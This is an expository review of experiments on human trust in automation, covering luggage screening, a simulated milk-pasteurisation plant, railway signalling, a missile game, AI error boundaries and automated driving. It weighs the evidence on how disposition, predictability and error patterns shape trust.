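Lee and See's explanation is that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do. They cited research on trust between people, in which high trusters were no more gullible than low trusters and better at predicting who would prove trustworthy. They also noted that in several studies of automation, some people's trust changed a great deal when a machine's capability changed, while other people's barely changed. If the responsive people are also the trusting ones, they would be quicker to notice that a machine was failing. Lee and See offered this only as a possibility for further research.

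Singh and colleagues' account of complacency does not help much here. It can explain why a trusting attitude has no effect in an easy task, so it may explain the null result in the luggage study, where students only had to look at bags. But participants in the flight simulation had three jobs at once, and that kind of workload should have led people with complacent attitudes to miss failures.

The small sample is another reason for caution. If Singh et al.'s 24 participants were evenly divided between the two kinds of reliability and between high and low scorers, each of the two percentages describes six people, and two or three unusually alert ones could account for much of the gap. Singh et al. also drew nearly the opposite conclusion from their data, that complacency potential was modestly related to poor monitoring. Among the high scorers, it correlated at −.42 with the detection of failures.

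The two results are compatible because high scorers could have caught more failures than low scorers on average, even if the most trusting high scorers caught fewer than other high scorers. The best monitors would then be people whose trust in machines is high but not extreme. However, a correlation of −.42 in a group of about twelve would not be statistically significant, so the evidence for this pattern is weak. The finding does show that a high score on a "complacency" scale is weak grounds for expecting carelessness.

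### The perfect automation schema

In the early 2000s Mary Dzindolet and colleagues offered a different account of how expectations shape the response to errors. It relies on the perfect automation schema, which is the expectation that machines hardly ever err. We expect people to make mistakes, so we learn little from one mistake by a human screener. If we expect a detector to be nearly perfect, one missed knife contradicts that expectation, and trust should collapse.

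The idea can be tested in two ways. If it is right, people who expect a machine to be nearly perfect should lose more trust after an error than people who expect less, and people in general should lose more trust in a machine than in a human who makes the same mistake.

*Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014) reports another luggage-screening task, in which 225 people searched 200 X-ray images for weapons with an automated aid whose reliability varied. People who expected automation to be trustworthy reacted more strongly when reliability fell, as the schema predicts, but also when it rose. The schema doesn't explain the second result, because a person who has written off a machine after its first failures should be slow to notice an improvement. Lee and See's suggestion that trusting people adjust better explains both results.

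The experimenters also tested why the two groups differed, by manipulating what people took to be the cause of the aid's errors. If a detector misses a knife lying under a laptop, for example, a screener who blames the software may learn only to trust it less. She may instead conclude that dense objects hide what is beneath them, and so learn which bags to check herself. The manipulation eliminated the difference between people with high and low expectations of automation. The paper concludes that attributing errors to causes outside the machine helps people understand when it will be more or less reliable. Expectations therefore seem to have affected trust at least partly through the explanations people gave for errors.

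Drzakowski's study offers some indirect evidence against a strong and universal schema. The students' average trust before the task was 2.89 on the five-point scale, just below the midpoint, and those who could choose whether to use the detector generally used it sparingly. However, they had heard that it was right only 85% or 65% of the time. They might have expected more of a detector they knew nothing about, but if so, a short description and a one-minute demonstration were enough to lower their expectations.

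### A broken promise in a maze

Gibson and colleagues tested whether people lose trust faster in a machine than in a person. Each of 49 students played a banker and started with $50 in a virtual bank account. In each of six rounds, the banker lent money to a "runner", who collected boxes in a virtual maze to earn more. The runner promised to repay the loan with half the earnings. The runner was a person for some students and a Nao, a small humanoid robot, for others. Students kept whatever was left in their account at the end.

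The runner's performance was prerecorded so that it was identical for everyone. The runner kept its promise in the first three rounds, returned less than it had promised in the fourth and fifth, and kept its promise again in the sixth. After each round, the students answered 11 questions adapted from Jian's checklist, with "the runner" in place of "the system". This design measures trust before, during and after a violation, whereas the luggage study measured it only once before the task and once after.

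Trust rose by about 0.27 points a round while the runner kept its promises. It fell by 1.06 points at the first broken promise and another 0.40 at the second. The fall was not significantly steeper for the robot than for the person, which counts against the perfect automation schema. However, Gibson and colleagues point out that they had told students the robot behaved in a "self-preserving manner", which gave it a reason to keep the money. The schema also concerns machines that are expected to perform without error, and a runner who keeps the money has not made an error but may seem dishonest. With only 49 students, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference between the robot and the person.

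Gibson and colleagues also looked at which personal traits predicted the changes in trust. They measured dispositional trust in other people with two questionnaires. One asked about particular groups, for example whether most experts tell the truth about the limits of their knowledge, and the other used broader statements such as "Trust others". Scores on the questionnaire about groups predicted how far trust fell at the first broken promise. A student who scored one point higher on it lost about half a point less trust. Scores on the broader questionnaire did not predict any of the changes in trust.

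Neither questionnaire significantly predicted how much students trusted the runner at the start. This reverses the pattern in the luggage study, where disposition was related to trust before use but had no visible effect later. A tendency to be suspicious predicted lower trust at the start, but the items on that scale were so weakly correlated (internal consistency of .38) that the result is hard to interpret.

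The smaller fall among trusting students is not strong evidence either. It was barely statistically significant, and the researchers had tested many possible predictors. They also left out the sixth round because their statistical model would not run with it, so the results do not show whether trusting students were quicker to forgive the runner once it kept its word again.

### Starting point or interpretation

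Lee and See thought that a person's general tendency to trust affects both how much they trust a machine at the start and how they interpret what it does. It might instead affect only initial trust, with everyone then responding to the machine's performance in the same way.

The equation that Lee and Moray fitted to operators' trust helps to distinguish the two views. If disposition affects only the starting point, people begin with different levels of trust but share the same time constant τ, which sets how fast trust adjusts, and the same c, the level of trust that the system's performance warrants. If disposition also affects interpretation, τ or c may differ between people who see the same performance.

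Drzakowski's correlations fit the simpler view. Disposition was related to trust at the start but hardly at all 20 minutes later, as one would expect if a first guess fades when evidence comes in. In 2026 researchers found that disposition also raises people's first estimates of an AI system's accuracy. But ratings at the beginning and end cannot rule out the other view. If one student reaches the warranted level of trust quickly and another reaches it slowly, but both do so by the end of the task, their final ratings will be the same. Only ratings taken during the task would show the difference.

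The 2014 study is harder to explain by a difference in starting trust alone. People who expected automation to be trustworthy responded more strongly to both good and bad performance. Higher starting trust could explain a steeper fall when a machine performs badly, but it leaves less room for trust to rise when the machine performs well. In the equation, a stronger response in both directions requires a smaller τ. The effect of changing the explanation for errors also suggests that more than starting trust differs, because a difference in starting trust alone should not disappear when people learn why the aid fails.

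The maze experiment also suggests an effect on interpretation, but in the opposite direction, since trusting students reacted less to the broken promise. This may be because the two studies measured different dispositions. Someone who expects automation to be trustworthy may treat every result as information about how good a particular machine is, while someone who trusts other people may be readier to excuse a partner who has let them down. The amount of evidence also differed, and excusing a partner is reasonable after one failure but much less so after twenty. The maze-runner broke its promise only once before the fall that the researchers analysed, whereas the screeners had 200 images from which to learn how the aid performed.

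Disposition probably shapes how people interpret errors, but the evidence does not yet show whether it generally makes them more or less forgiving. To settle this, an experimenter would need to measure the same participants' trust in people and in machines, show them all the same errors, and ask for a rating after each.

The uncertainty matters less than it might seem for an airport choosing or training screeners. Rejecting applicants who score high on complacency potential would not have improved error detection among Drzakowski's students, and in the flight simulation it might have removed the better monitors. Teaching screeners which bags the detector gets wrong, and why, is more promising, because in the 2014 study changing how people explained errors eliminated the effect of their expectations.

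## A simulated milk plant: whether trust begins with predictability

A screener who learns which bags a detector gets wrong can predict its failures. In *Trust in close relationships* (1985), Rempel, Holmes and Zanna proposed an influential theory about couples, in which trust in a particular partner begins with this kind of prediction. The human-factors researcher Bonnie Muir applied the theory to machines. Experiments with a simulated dairy tested her version and found that trust did not develop in the order she expected.

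### From couples to machines

In the theory, trust has three components, and each supplies evidence for the next. Predictability concerns what a partner does. A few weeks into a relationship, a woman may know only that her boyfriend phones when he promises to. If he continues to keep his word, she may conclude that he is a reliable person. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna call this belief about his character dependability. Faith goes beyond the evidence, as when she feels sure that he would look after her through a long illness, although neither of them has ever been seriously ill.

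The survey behind the theory can't show that trust develops in this order, because its participants were established couples. The researchers could separate the three components but could not observe trust beginning. Some forty years later, in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel calls the study "seriously under-powered" and its results preliminary. He still defends its main idea, that people may bring a general readiness to trust into a relationship but the trust they develop is specific to that pair.

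Muir adapted the three components to machines. A machine is predictable if it acts consistently in a given situation, and dependable if operators can rely on it as a whole. Faith is their expectation that it will handle situations in which they have not yet seen it work. In 1994 she predicted that trust in an unfamiliar machine would rest first on predictability, then on dependability, and finally on faith.

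### The plant and its faults

In the simulation, raw milk collects in a vat, and a pump sends it through a heater. A valve then sorts the milk by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85°C counts as pasteurised and flows to the output vat. Cooler milk goes back for reheating, and hotter milk has burnt and goes to waste. The operator tries to pasteurise as much as possible without letting the first vat run empty. She can set the pump's flow rate herself or leave it to an automatic controller, and can switch between the two at any time.

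John Lee, who later wrote the 2004 review with See, ran four experiments with a plant of this kind for *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992). In the first experiment, some faults were brief and others continuous, and their effects on trust lasted for several trials. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, a 2020 thesis by Jieun Lee, describes the pattern that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992. Trust was lowest when a fault first appeared, then rose again even if the fault continued, though not to its earlier level. The machine had not improved, so operators had probably learned to work around the fault or had lowered their standards.

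John Lee also found that some operators leaned towards manual or automatic control more than their trust and self-confidence could explain. In his third experiment, these biases corresponded to the operators' general attitudes to automation. Two people who trust a particular controller equally may therefore rely on it differently because their general attitudes differ.

Muir and Moray introduced faults in how the pump responded to commands and in how the display reported its flow. The pump and the display could each be accurate, wrong by a constant amount or wrong by a varying amount. An operator can allow for a constant error by asking for a little less milk, or by reading the display as slightly too high, but she can't correct an error that changes each time.

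Operators rated the pump by marking a 100-millimetre line that ran from "none at all" to "extremely high". They rated how far they trusted the pump overall, and how far they could predict its behaviour from moment to moment (predictability), count on it to do its job (dependability), and expect it to cope with other states of the system in future (faith).

### Faith came first

In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray compared how well each of the three ratings predicted overall trust at different points in the operators' experience. Faith was the best predictor at first, then dependability, and finally predictability, which was the reverse of the order Muir had expected.

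Lee and See explain the result by what operators knew at each point. Operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before they had seen much of it at work, so they could trust it to do what its designers intended, even with little evidence that it would. In a similar example Lee and See take from research on television sets, people thought that a set showing only news had better content than one showing all kinds of programme.

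Lee and See replace successive stages of trust with three kinds of information: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). A couple usually begin with performance, because each can watch what the other does. A new employee, however, may have to use a machine on her first morning with only the manual to go on. The order in which trust develops therefore depends on the order in which people get the information, and a designer could change it by changing the training.

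Predictability still mattered in the original experiment. According to Jieun Lee, operators' trust tended to grow with experience when the pump was accurate or had a constant error, but not when the error varied. Muir and Moray also found that any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even one that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. An operator who notices a harmless irregularity can't be sure the next one will be harmless too.

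The loss of trust was fairly specific. Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component or to other systems. Operators seem to have judged the pump as a unit, separately from the rest of the plant.

### Twelve students and a rebuilt plant

Jieun Lee rebuilt the simulation and repeated the experiment with 12 male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. The students trained for at least eight sessions and then ran nine versions of the plant, one for each combination of pump and display fault. Three students let the vat run empty and crashed the plant, so the analysis included only the other nine.

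Dependability was the best predictor of trust at every point. The table shows how much of the variation in overall trust each rating accounted for on its own.

| When operators gave the ratings | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| After first using the automatic pump | 42% | 90% | 45% |
| After the first training session | 83% | 92% | 69% |
| After the last training session | 42% | 86% | 26% |
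| After the last run with no faults | 69% | 90% | 52% |

These percentages are very uncertain. With nine people, an observed 42% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about zero to 84%. At two of the four points, the ratings of predictability and dependability were also so closely related that the regression could not reliably separate them. The difference between dependability (92%) and predictability (83%) after the first training session is therefore almost meaningless.

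The wording of the questions also favors dependability. Saying that you can count on a pump to do its job is nearly the same as saying that you trust it, so the two answers should agree whatever trust is based on. Predictability is more distinct from trust. For example, an operator may find a pump perfectly predictable because it always delivers too much milk, and not trust it.

The studies also disagree about what trust depends on most. Muir and Moray concluded that it depended mainly on the pump's perceived competence, while Jieun Lee found that perceived responsibility predicted trust better in eight of the nine versions of the plant. This disagreement is hard to interpret because the questionnaire used similar wording for the two qualities. It measured competence partly by asking whether the pump performed its function properly, and responsibility partly by asking whether it performed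 the task it was designed to do. Few people would distinguish between these questions, and the two ratings correlated at .79.

A more basic problem is that the best predictor of trust may not be its basis. Suppose nine operators all rate a pump's predictability at 90, while their trust in it ranges from 60 to 95. Predictability then accounts for none of the differences in trust, because all nine rated it the same. Yet all nine might stop trusting the pump if it began to behave erratically. The regressions show what distinguishes more trusting operators from less trusting ones at a given time. Muir's theory concerns how each person's trust develops, so testing it requires following individuals over time or changing the machine's predictability.

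### What the faults did to trust

The faults in the rebuilt plant did change its predictability, and here the evidence is mixed. Trust averaged 83 out of 100 when the display was accurate, 79 when it always read 10% too high, and 75 when its error varied. We would expect this order if people mind an error less when they can allow for it, but only the difference between the accurate display and the one with varying error was statistically significant.

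The conditions ranked differently when the faults were in the pump itself. Trust averaged about 80 both when the pump was accurate and when its error varied, and 76 when its error was constant, but none of these differences was significant. Trust also grew from 77 to 80 over the four runs with the varying error, which it had not done in the original experiment.

The sizes of the errors probably explain much of this. The constant error was 10%, but the varying error had a standard deviation of only 2%, so it usually changed the flow of milk much less. Students scored an average of 95 with the varying error and 91 with the constant one. Although nine of the 12 noticed that something was wrong, they could not say how faults in the pump differed from faults in the display. An error that people can't identify is a poor test of whether they mind its unpredictability. A fair test would match the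 two kinds of error for size, as researchers try to do in experiments on patterned and random failure.

### Have people changed since the 1980s?

Jieun Lee suggests that the results differ because automation has become familiar. The students in Tsukuba left the pump on automatic about 64% of the time, compared with about 12% for Muir and Moray's operators, whom the thesis dates to the 1980s. People who have grown up with automatic machines may start by assuming that a machine can do its job, so they need no leap of faith.

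The explanation is plausible, but the decade was not the only difference between the two groups. Muir and Moray's operators scored higher even though they used the automation much less, so they may have been better at running the pump by hand. Jieun Lee had difficulty reproducing the task exactly because some of the original settings were missing. The new plant also ran at a lower flow rate, which may have made its workings harder to understand. The students were Japanese, and Lee and See cite survey evidence that people in Japan have less general trust in others than Americans do.

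Later replications removed one of these differences, the students' field of study. The original study had used engineering students, so Long, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, ran one experiment with students in general and another with engineering students. In both, dependability was the best predictor of trust at first, and predictability and faith became important later. An engineering background therefore doesn't explain the failure to reproduce the original order. But this evidence is not fully independent, because Jieun Lee also took part in this work and the experiments used a reprogrammed version of the same plant.

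The replications give good reason to doubt that trust in machines generally begins with faith. They are weaker evidence that it begins with dependability, because that result could come from the wording of the questionnaire. They also do not show that public familiarity changed the order, since none of them compared familiar and unfamiliar users in the same experiment.

### From the milk plant to the motorway

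A larger experiment in the same thesis extended the test to driving. Jieun Lee recruited 56 people aged 19 to 75 who had never taken part in a study of automated driving, and put them in a simulated car that steered and controlled its own speed. The first two drives were faultless. On a bend in the third, the car stopped driving itself and gave the driver five seconds' warning to take over, either because fog had blocked its sensors (for half the drivers) or because the system had malfunctioned (for the other half). The fourth drive was faultless again.

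Half the drivers had learned beforehand that fog or a broken sensor could cause such a failure, and what the warning would look like. The other half knew only that they might have to take over. The extra information had no significant effect on how much drivers trusted the car. Trust fell by less than four points on average after the failure and rose above its pre-failure level after the next drive.

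Dependability was again usually the best predictor of trust, but predictability became more closely related to trust as drivers gained experience. In the better-informed group, predictability accounted for about 41% of the variation in trust after the instructions and after each of the first three drives, including a practice drive. This rose to 56% after the failure and 69% after the fourth drive. In the other group, it rose from 45% after the instructions to 76% at the end. This pattern resembles the last step in Muir and Moray's order. People may find it hard to judge whether they can predict a machine until it has done something that tests their prediction.

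The pattern is less certain in smaller groups. Among the 14 better-informed drivers whose car malfunctioned, predictability accounted for 90% of the variation in trust after the failure, compared with 5% among the 14 whose car met fog. The type of failure may matter, but one or two unusual drivers could greatly change either figure. The thesis also prints the same question for dependability and faith, which weakens the comparison between them. This may be a printing error, since drivers' answers to the two differed.

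### Signallers who know when to step in

Operators in a laboratory have a few hours to learn how a machine behaves, whereas railway signallers in Britain have worked for decades with Automatic Route Setting, which uses the timetable to choose and set each train's path through the network. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed experienced signallers in four control centres for 90 minutes and recorded when they monitored the system, intervened or did something else. The signallers also filled in a questionnaire on nine aspects of trust, including reliability, competence, predictability and faith.

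The system can run every timetabled train in normal conditions, but it does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict this from experience. If they expect a bad choice, they can set the route themselves first, or disable the automation on that stretch of track and leave it running elsewhere. Earlier research that Balfe and colleagues cite found that signallers often intervened in these ways but rarely switched the whole system off, and then generally only during extreme disruption.

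This behaviour suggests trust of the most specific kind. A signaller can see from the delays on her screen that the timetable has broken down and recognise that the system is likely to choose badly, without trusting it less in general. But disruption also gives signallers other reasons to take control, such as instructions from colleagues that the system has not received.

Understanding of the automation was the strongest of the nine aspects of trust, whereas laboratory studies have usually pointed to reliability and competence. The difference may come from the railway's high safety standards. If every signaller works with a highly reliable system, opinions of its reliability should vary little, and signallers differ instead in how well they know how it behaves. Balfe and colleagues expected other aspects of trust to emerge for this reason. The finding does not mean that signallers would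 tolerate an unreliable system if they understood it.

The milk plant and railway studies suggest that predictability supports specific trust mainly by helping users judge when to rely on a machine. An operator who foresees that a pump will deliver too much milk can use it safely, and a signaller who foresees a bad route can prevent it. But trust need not begin with predictability, and predictability alone doesn't make users think well of a machine.

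### What kind of trust is faith?

Faith is a form of specific trust, since operators are asked whether this pump will cope in future. But an operator who has barely used the pump has to answer from the description she has read, what she knows of similar machines, or her general readiness to trust automation. Two operators with the same manual might therefore differ in faith only because one trusts machines more. None of the plant experiments shows how much of early faith comes from general trust, but if the luggage study's findings apply here, that share shrinks with use.

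Faith can also rest on knowledge of the particular machine. When Jieun Lee repeated the plant experiment with engineering students, dependability was the best predictor of trust at most points, but faith was the best predictor when students understood how all the parts of the plant worked. Someone who knows why a pump responds as it does has reason to expect it to handle a flow rate she has never tried. This is closer to what Rempel, Holmes and Zanna meant by faith, since faith in a partner draws on years of knowing that person.

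Two operators can therefore give the same high rating for faith but respond differently to a fault. Suppose a new operator and an experienced one both rate their faith in the pump at 90, and the pump then fails at a high flow rate. The new operator has no experience with the pump to judge the failure by, and may conclude that the manual was wrong about it. The experienced operator may know that a worn seal causes trouble only at high flow, and keep trusting the pump at lower rates. To tell whether faith is general or specific, a researcher needs to ask what operators know about the machine as well as how much faith they have in it.

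## Agents that fail in a pattern and agents that fail at random

The constant and varying errors in the milk plant experiment differed in size, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of predictability on trust. Few experiments compare patterned and random failures at the same reliability. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared patterns of AI error.

Three claims about predictable failure are easy to confuse. The first is that it raises trust. The second is that it improves calibration, so that people rely on a system where it works and step in where it doesn't. The third and strongest is that it makes up for low reliability, so that a poor but predictable system is as useful as a better but erratic one. A result can support one claim without supporting the others, since people might like a predictable system more but use it no better.

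### Five agents in a missile game

Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, built a computer game in which the player shoots down missiles falling on cities. An agent, a program that moves the crosshair, helped with aiming. Only the player could fire, and she could take over the crosshair at any moment. Players had to correct the agent's aim while more missiles were on the way, whereas in most earlier experiments people had time to consider a recommendation before accepting or rejecting it.

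Thirty people aged 19 to 38, most of them postgraduates, played alone first, then played three 90-second rounds with each of five agents. A new missile appeared every four seconds in the easiest round and every second in the hardest. After each round, players rated the statement "I can trust the agent" from 1 to 11. The researchers measured reliance by how long players steered the crosshair themselves, and workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task feels.

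The agent Epsilon aimed perfectly. Playing without a human, Alpha and Gamma hit about 70% of missiles, while Beta and Delta hit about 30%. Alpha and Beta tended to miss in one direction, such as above and to the right of the target. The program picked this direction at random for each player and then kept it the same. Gamma and Delta scattered their aim around the target. A player could therefore learn to nudge Alpha's crosshair the same way each time, but had to work out a new correction for each of Gamma's misses.

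| Agent | Reliability and errors | Trust (1–11) | Seconds the player steered | Workload | Missiles destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 25.1 | | 64% |
| Epsilon | Perfect | 10.6 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 98% |
| Alpha | High, patterned | 7.8 | 5.3 | 9.6 | 82% |
| Gamma | High, random | 6.3 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 72% |
| Beta | Low, patterned | 2.16 | 24.2 | 14.6 | 60% |
| Delta | Low, random | 2.17 | 27.7 | 15.5 | 58% |

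Predictability made a large difference between the two reliable agents. Players trusted Alpha about 1.5 points more than Gamma. With Alpha, they also steered for half as long, found the game less demanding and destroyed more missiles.

Predictability made almost no difference to trust in the two unreliable agents, whose scores were within a hundredth of a point of each other. Players steered for 3.5 seconds (about 13%) less per round with Beta than with the other unreliable agent, and rated their workload 0.85 points lower. The difference in workload was barely statistically significant, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the difference in steering was significant. With either agent, players destroyed fewer missiles than they had alone. Daronnat and colleagues report that players trusted predictable agents more on average, but that difference came entirely from the two reliable agents.

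Players steered for about as long with Beta and Delta as they had with no agent, so they had largely stopped relying on either one. The researchers concede that they set the low reliability too low for players to notice how the errors differed. Trust in both agents was also near the bottom of the scale, which made any difference hard to detect. An agent that hit half the missiles would have made a better test.

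Even so, reliability affected trust more than predictability did over this range. Raising an agent's success rate from 30% to 70% added 4 to 6 points of trust, while making its errors predictable added at most 1.5.

These are all differences in specific trust. The same thirty people gave average ratings ranging from about 2 to almost 11 within an hour, which is too short for their general attitude to automation to have changed much. The researchers measured that attitude with the complacency scale from the luggage study, but the players' scores were too similar to divide them into more and less trusting groups.

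### Learning where an agent fails

With Alpha, players could learn how the agent would miss. Many systems instead fail on a particular kind of case, and the user has to learn when to step in. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. To study how people learn this boundary, they used a game in which players decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer, and the player could accept it or press a button to compute the right one. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and computing earned nothing. Players could not judge the objects themselves, so they could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

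As with the invoice aids, an agent that errs in a known pattern is worth more than an equally reliable one that errs at random. Suppose two agents each judge 85 of 100 objects correctly. The patterned agent is wrong about all 15 small circles and right about everything else, while the random agent's 15 errors could fall anywhere. With these payoffs, a player who knows the pattern earns 85 × 4 = 340 cents by computing the small circles and accepting the other 85 recommendations. If she accepts all of the random agent's recommendations, she earns 85 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 100 cents.

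The gap grows as reliability falls. If r is the share of objects an agent gets right, a player who knows the pattern earns 4r cents per object with the patterned agent. Accepting everything from the random agent earns 4r − 16(1 − r), or 20r − 16, which is positive only if r is above 0.8. If the random agent is right 70% of the time, the player therefore does better by ignoring it and computing every answer. A patterned agent with the same reliability earns the player 280 cents per 100 objects, and a random one would have to be right 94% of the time to match it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* reaches a similar conclusion from its game-playing AIs, that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make a better partner than a more capable one that is hard to understand.

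The calculation assumes that the player knows the pattern from the start, but learning it costs money. If she accepts five wrong recommendations before she sees the pattern, she loses 80 cents and ends with 260. Bansal and colleagues traced the decisions of one player whose Marvin was wrong about every small circle. She first learned to override it on small red circles, but then made a mistake on small blue ones. She treated the colours separately until another mistake led her to connect them, and she made most of her wrong decisions before round 45.

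Some patterns are also easier to learn than others. Players earned more when one rule covered all of Marvin's errors than when they needed two, such as "red squares, and also small circles". They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, since any of these might have been the cause. Rules that held only most of the time were also harder to learn. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players to exclude careless ones. This may also have removed some who tried and failed to find the rule, so learning was probably harder than the results suggest.

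The study supports the claim about calibration, at least for simple patterns and immediate feedback. It measured only decisions and earnings, so it can't show whether the players who had learned the rule trusted Marvin more.

### Regular errors that look like incompetence

Trust depends on which cases an aid fails on, as well as on whether its failures follow a pattern. A user could work well with an aid that fails only on cases she finds easy, because she could handle those herself and leave the hard ones to the machine. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested such aids in 2006, in two experiments in which people looked for targets with automated help. In the first, the aid missed targets on easy trials for some participants and on difficult trials for others. People whose aid failed on easy trials trusted it less, and they disagreed with it more even on the difficult trials, where they most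 needed it.

The second experiment included false alarms as well as misses and had a similar result. It is less clear evidence about patterns, because the aid that failed on easy cases also failed on difficult ones. Its failures covered a wider range of cases, so people had a better reason to doubt it everywhere than they did in the first experiment.

*Learning From the Slips of Others*, a 2018 paper on brain activity and trust in machines, attributes the effect to how much an error stands out. People notice an error most when they could easily have done the task themselves, and such an error clashes with their idea of what the system can do. Hoff and Bashir's explanation is that an error on an easy task looks like a lack of basic competence, which would also account for the distrust on difficult trials. A colleague who overlooks a knife in plain view probably won't find one hidden in a hairdryer,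 but this rule often doesn't hold for machines.

Later researchers have generally accepted the finding, and *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* still cited it as established in 2025. A large experiment with generative AI has since failed to find the same effect on reliance. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents. A higher bid gave them a better chance of using the tool, so the bids measured reliance.

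Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy errors and 25 after hard ones, but the difference was not significant. Participants expected AI to be slightly less useful after easy errors than after hard ones. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones.

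Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's reactions to a system's errors depend on whether they expect those errors and how clearly they can see where the system fails. Errors on easy diagrams fit expectations less well, but participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, so both patterns were fairly clear. That may be why the bids hardly differed. People may also have become used to AI failing at simple tasks, which would explain why the effect appeared among those who follow AI least.

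The experiment may have missed a real effect of where the errors fall. A participant who concluded that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, so her average bid might not change. Madhavan and colleagues found their effect by looking at difficult trials separately. Bids also changed only slightly in response to errors of any kind. Someone trying to earn as much as possible would bid 50 cents multiplied by the chance of success. Assuming that her own prompts work as well as the ones she saw, that is 45 cents for a tool that succeeds nine times in ten and 25 cents for one that succeeds half the time. Her bid would drop by 20 cents, but actual bids dropped by only 6. A measure that captures less than a third of a large change in reliability could easily miss a smaller effect like this one. The 2006 result remains good evidence about detection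 aids, but how far it extends to generative AI is uncertain.

### A robot that repeats its mistakes

A pattern can also be the same failure repeated. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six shape puzzles with a one-armed robot. In the second, fourth and sixth puzzles, the robot either froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to grip a piece and carried on with an empty gripper. Eighteen participants saw the same failure three times, and the other 36 saw each of the three failures once.

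Trust fell from 6.66 on a seven-point scale before any failure to 5.69 after the first. It then stayed slightly higher among people who saw the same failure again than among those who saw a new one. The paper's abstract presents this difference as a finding, but it was not statistically significant (p = .36). Varied failures made the robot seem less intelligent than repeated ones after the second failure, but not after the third. There was no clear difference in trust even though one of the four trust questions asked how consistent the robot was, which might have favoured the robot that repeated its failure. With only 18 people in the repeated-failure group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

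The robot's response to a failure mattered more. Each participant saw three responses, one per failure. In one, the robot continued without acknowledging the failure. In another, it played a message saying that something might have gone wrong and asking the participant to fix any problems. In the third, it played a message in which it named the fault and apologised, and it corrected a misplaced or missing piece itself.

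When the robot misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, people trusted it more after either message than after silence. The vague message raised trust about as much as the specific one, even though it left the repair to the participant. Neither message helped when the robot froze, perhaps because there was nothing to fix and some people thought the pause was normal processing time.

After a silent failure, some participants had been unsure whether to step in. One recalled, "I didn't know what I should do next." The messages removed that doubt, but they came after the failure and did not tell participants when to expect the next one, so they did not let participants prepare as an advance warning would. The study by Tabatabaei and colleagues therefore supports the claim that acknowledging an error limits the damage to trust more strongly than the claim that a repeated error does less damage.

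### A car that gives way and a car that keeps drivers guessing

A system can be hard to predict without making any errors, and its designers may want it to be unpredictable. If drivers learn that an automated car always gives way, they may stop letting it merge. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of controlling a car that has to merge repeatedly in front of the same driver. One made the car's intentions clear and leaned towards giving way. Another chose movements that kept the driver unsure whether the car would yield, and leaned towards pushing in. The third switched between the two depending on how recent merges had gone.

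Thirty people drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals and met each controller 20 times. On seven-point scales, their median trust was 5 for the car that gave way, 2 for the unpredictable one and 3 for the one that switched. Median comfort was 5, 2 and 4, respectively. Drivers also found it easier to anticipate the car that gave way than the one that switched (6 versus 4).

The results fit the claim that unpredictability lowers trust and comfort, but the least predictable car was also the most assertive, so the two effects can't be separated. The trust question asked whether the car would behave safely, and a driver may distrust a car that cuts in front of her even if she knows exactly when it will do so. Mun and colleagues built a controller that was both assertive and easy to predict, but they tested it only with simulated drivers. Testing it with human drivers would have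 shown how much of the lost trust was due to unpredictability.

Predictability also had a drawback. Drivers were good at anticipating the car that gave way, and they trusted it most. But as the encounters went on, they increasingly took advantage of it and left it less room to merge, so it did worse at its own task.

### Feeling able to predict a system

People can be wrong about how well they can predict a machine. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) showed 200 people the output of a program that labelled the mood of sentences as positive or negative. They added different amounts of randomness to the program for different groups. Participants predicted its labels for new sentences, then rated how predictable they found it and how much they trusted it.

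Randomness made people's predictions worse, but it did not significantly lower their trust or their sense that the program was predictable. That sense correlated at .56 with trust but at only .05 with the number of labels people predicted correctly. In a statistical model that accounted for trust and other ratings, feeling able to predict the program was modestly associated with actually predicting it, and people who trusted the program more predicted it worse.

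Schuff and colleagues suggest that participants relied on their own reading of a sentence and mistook it for knowledge of the program. Anyone can see that "I like it!" is positive and expect the program to classify it that way. Players of the missile game could not rely on their own judgment in this way, because they could watch the crosshair drift off target in a new direction each time. This would explain why randomness lowered trust in a reliable agent in the game but not in Schuff and colleagues' study. This evidence suggests that predictability raises trust when users can see it, and that an erratic system may keep their trust until they notice that it is erratic.

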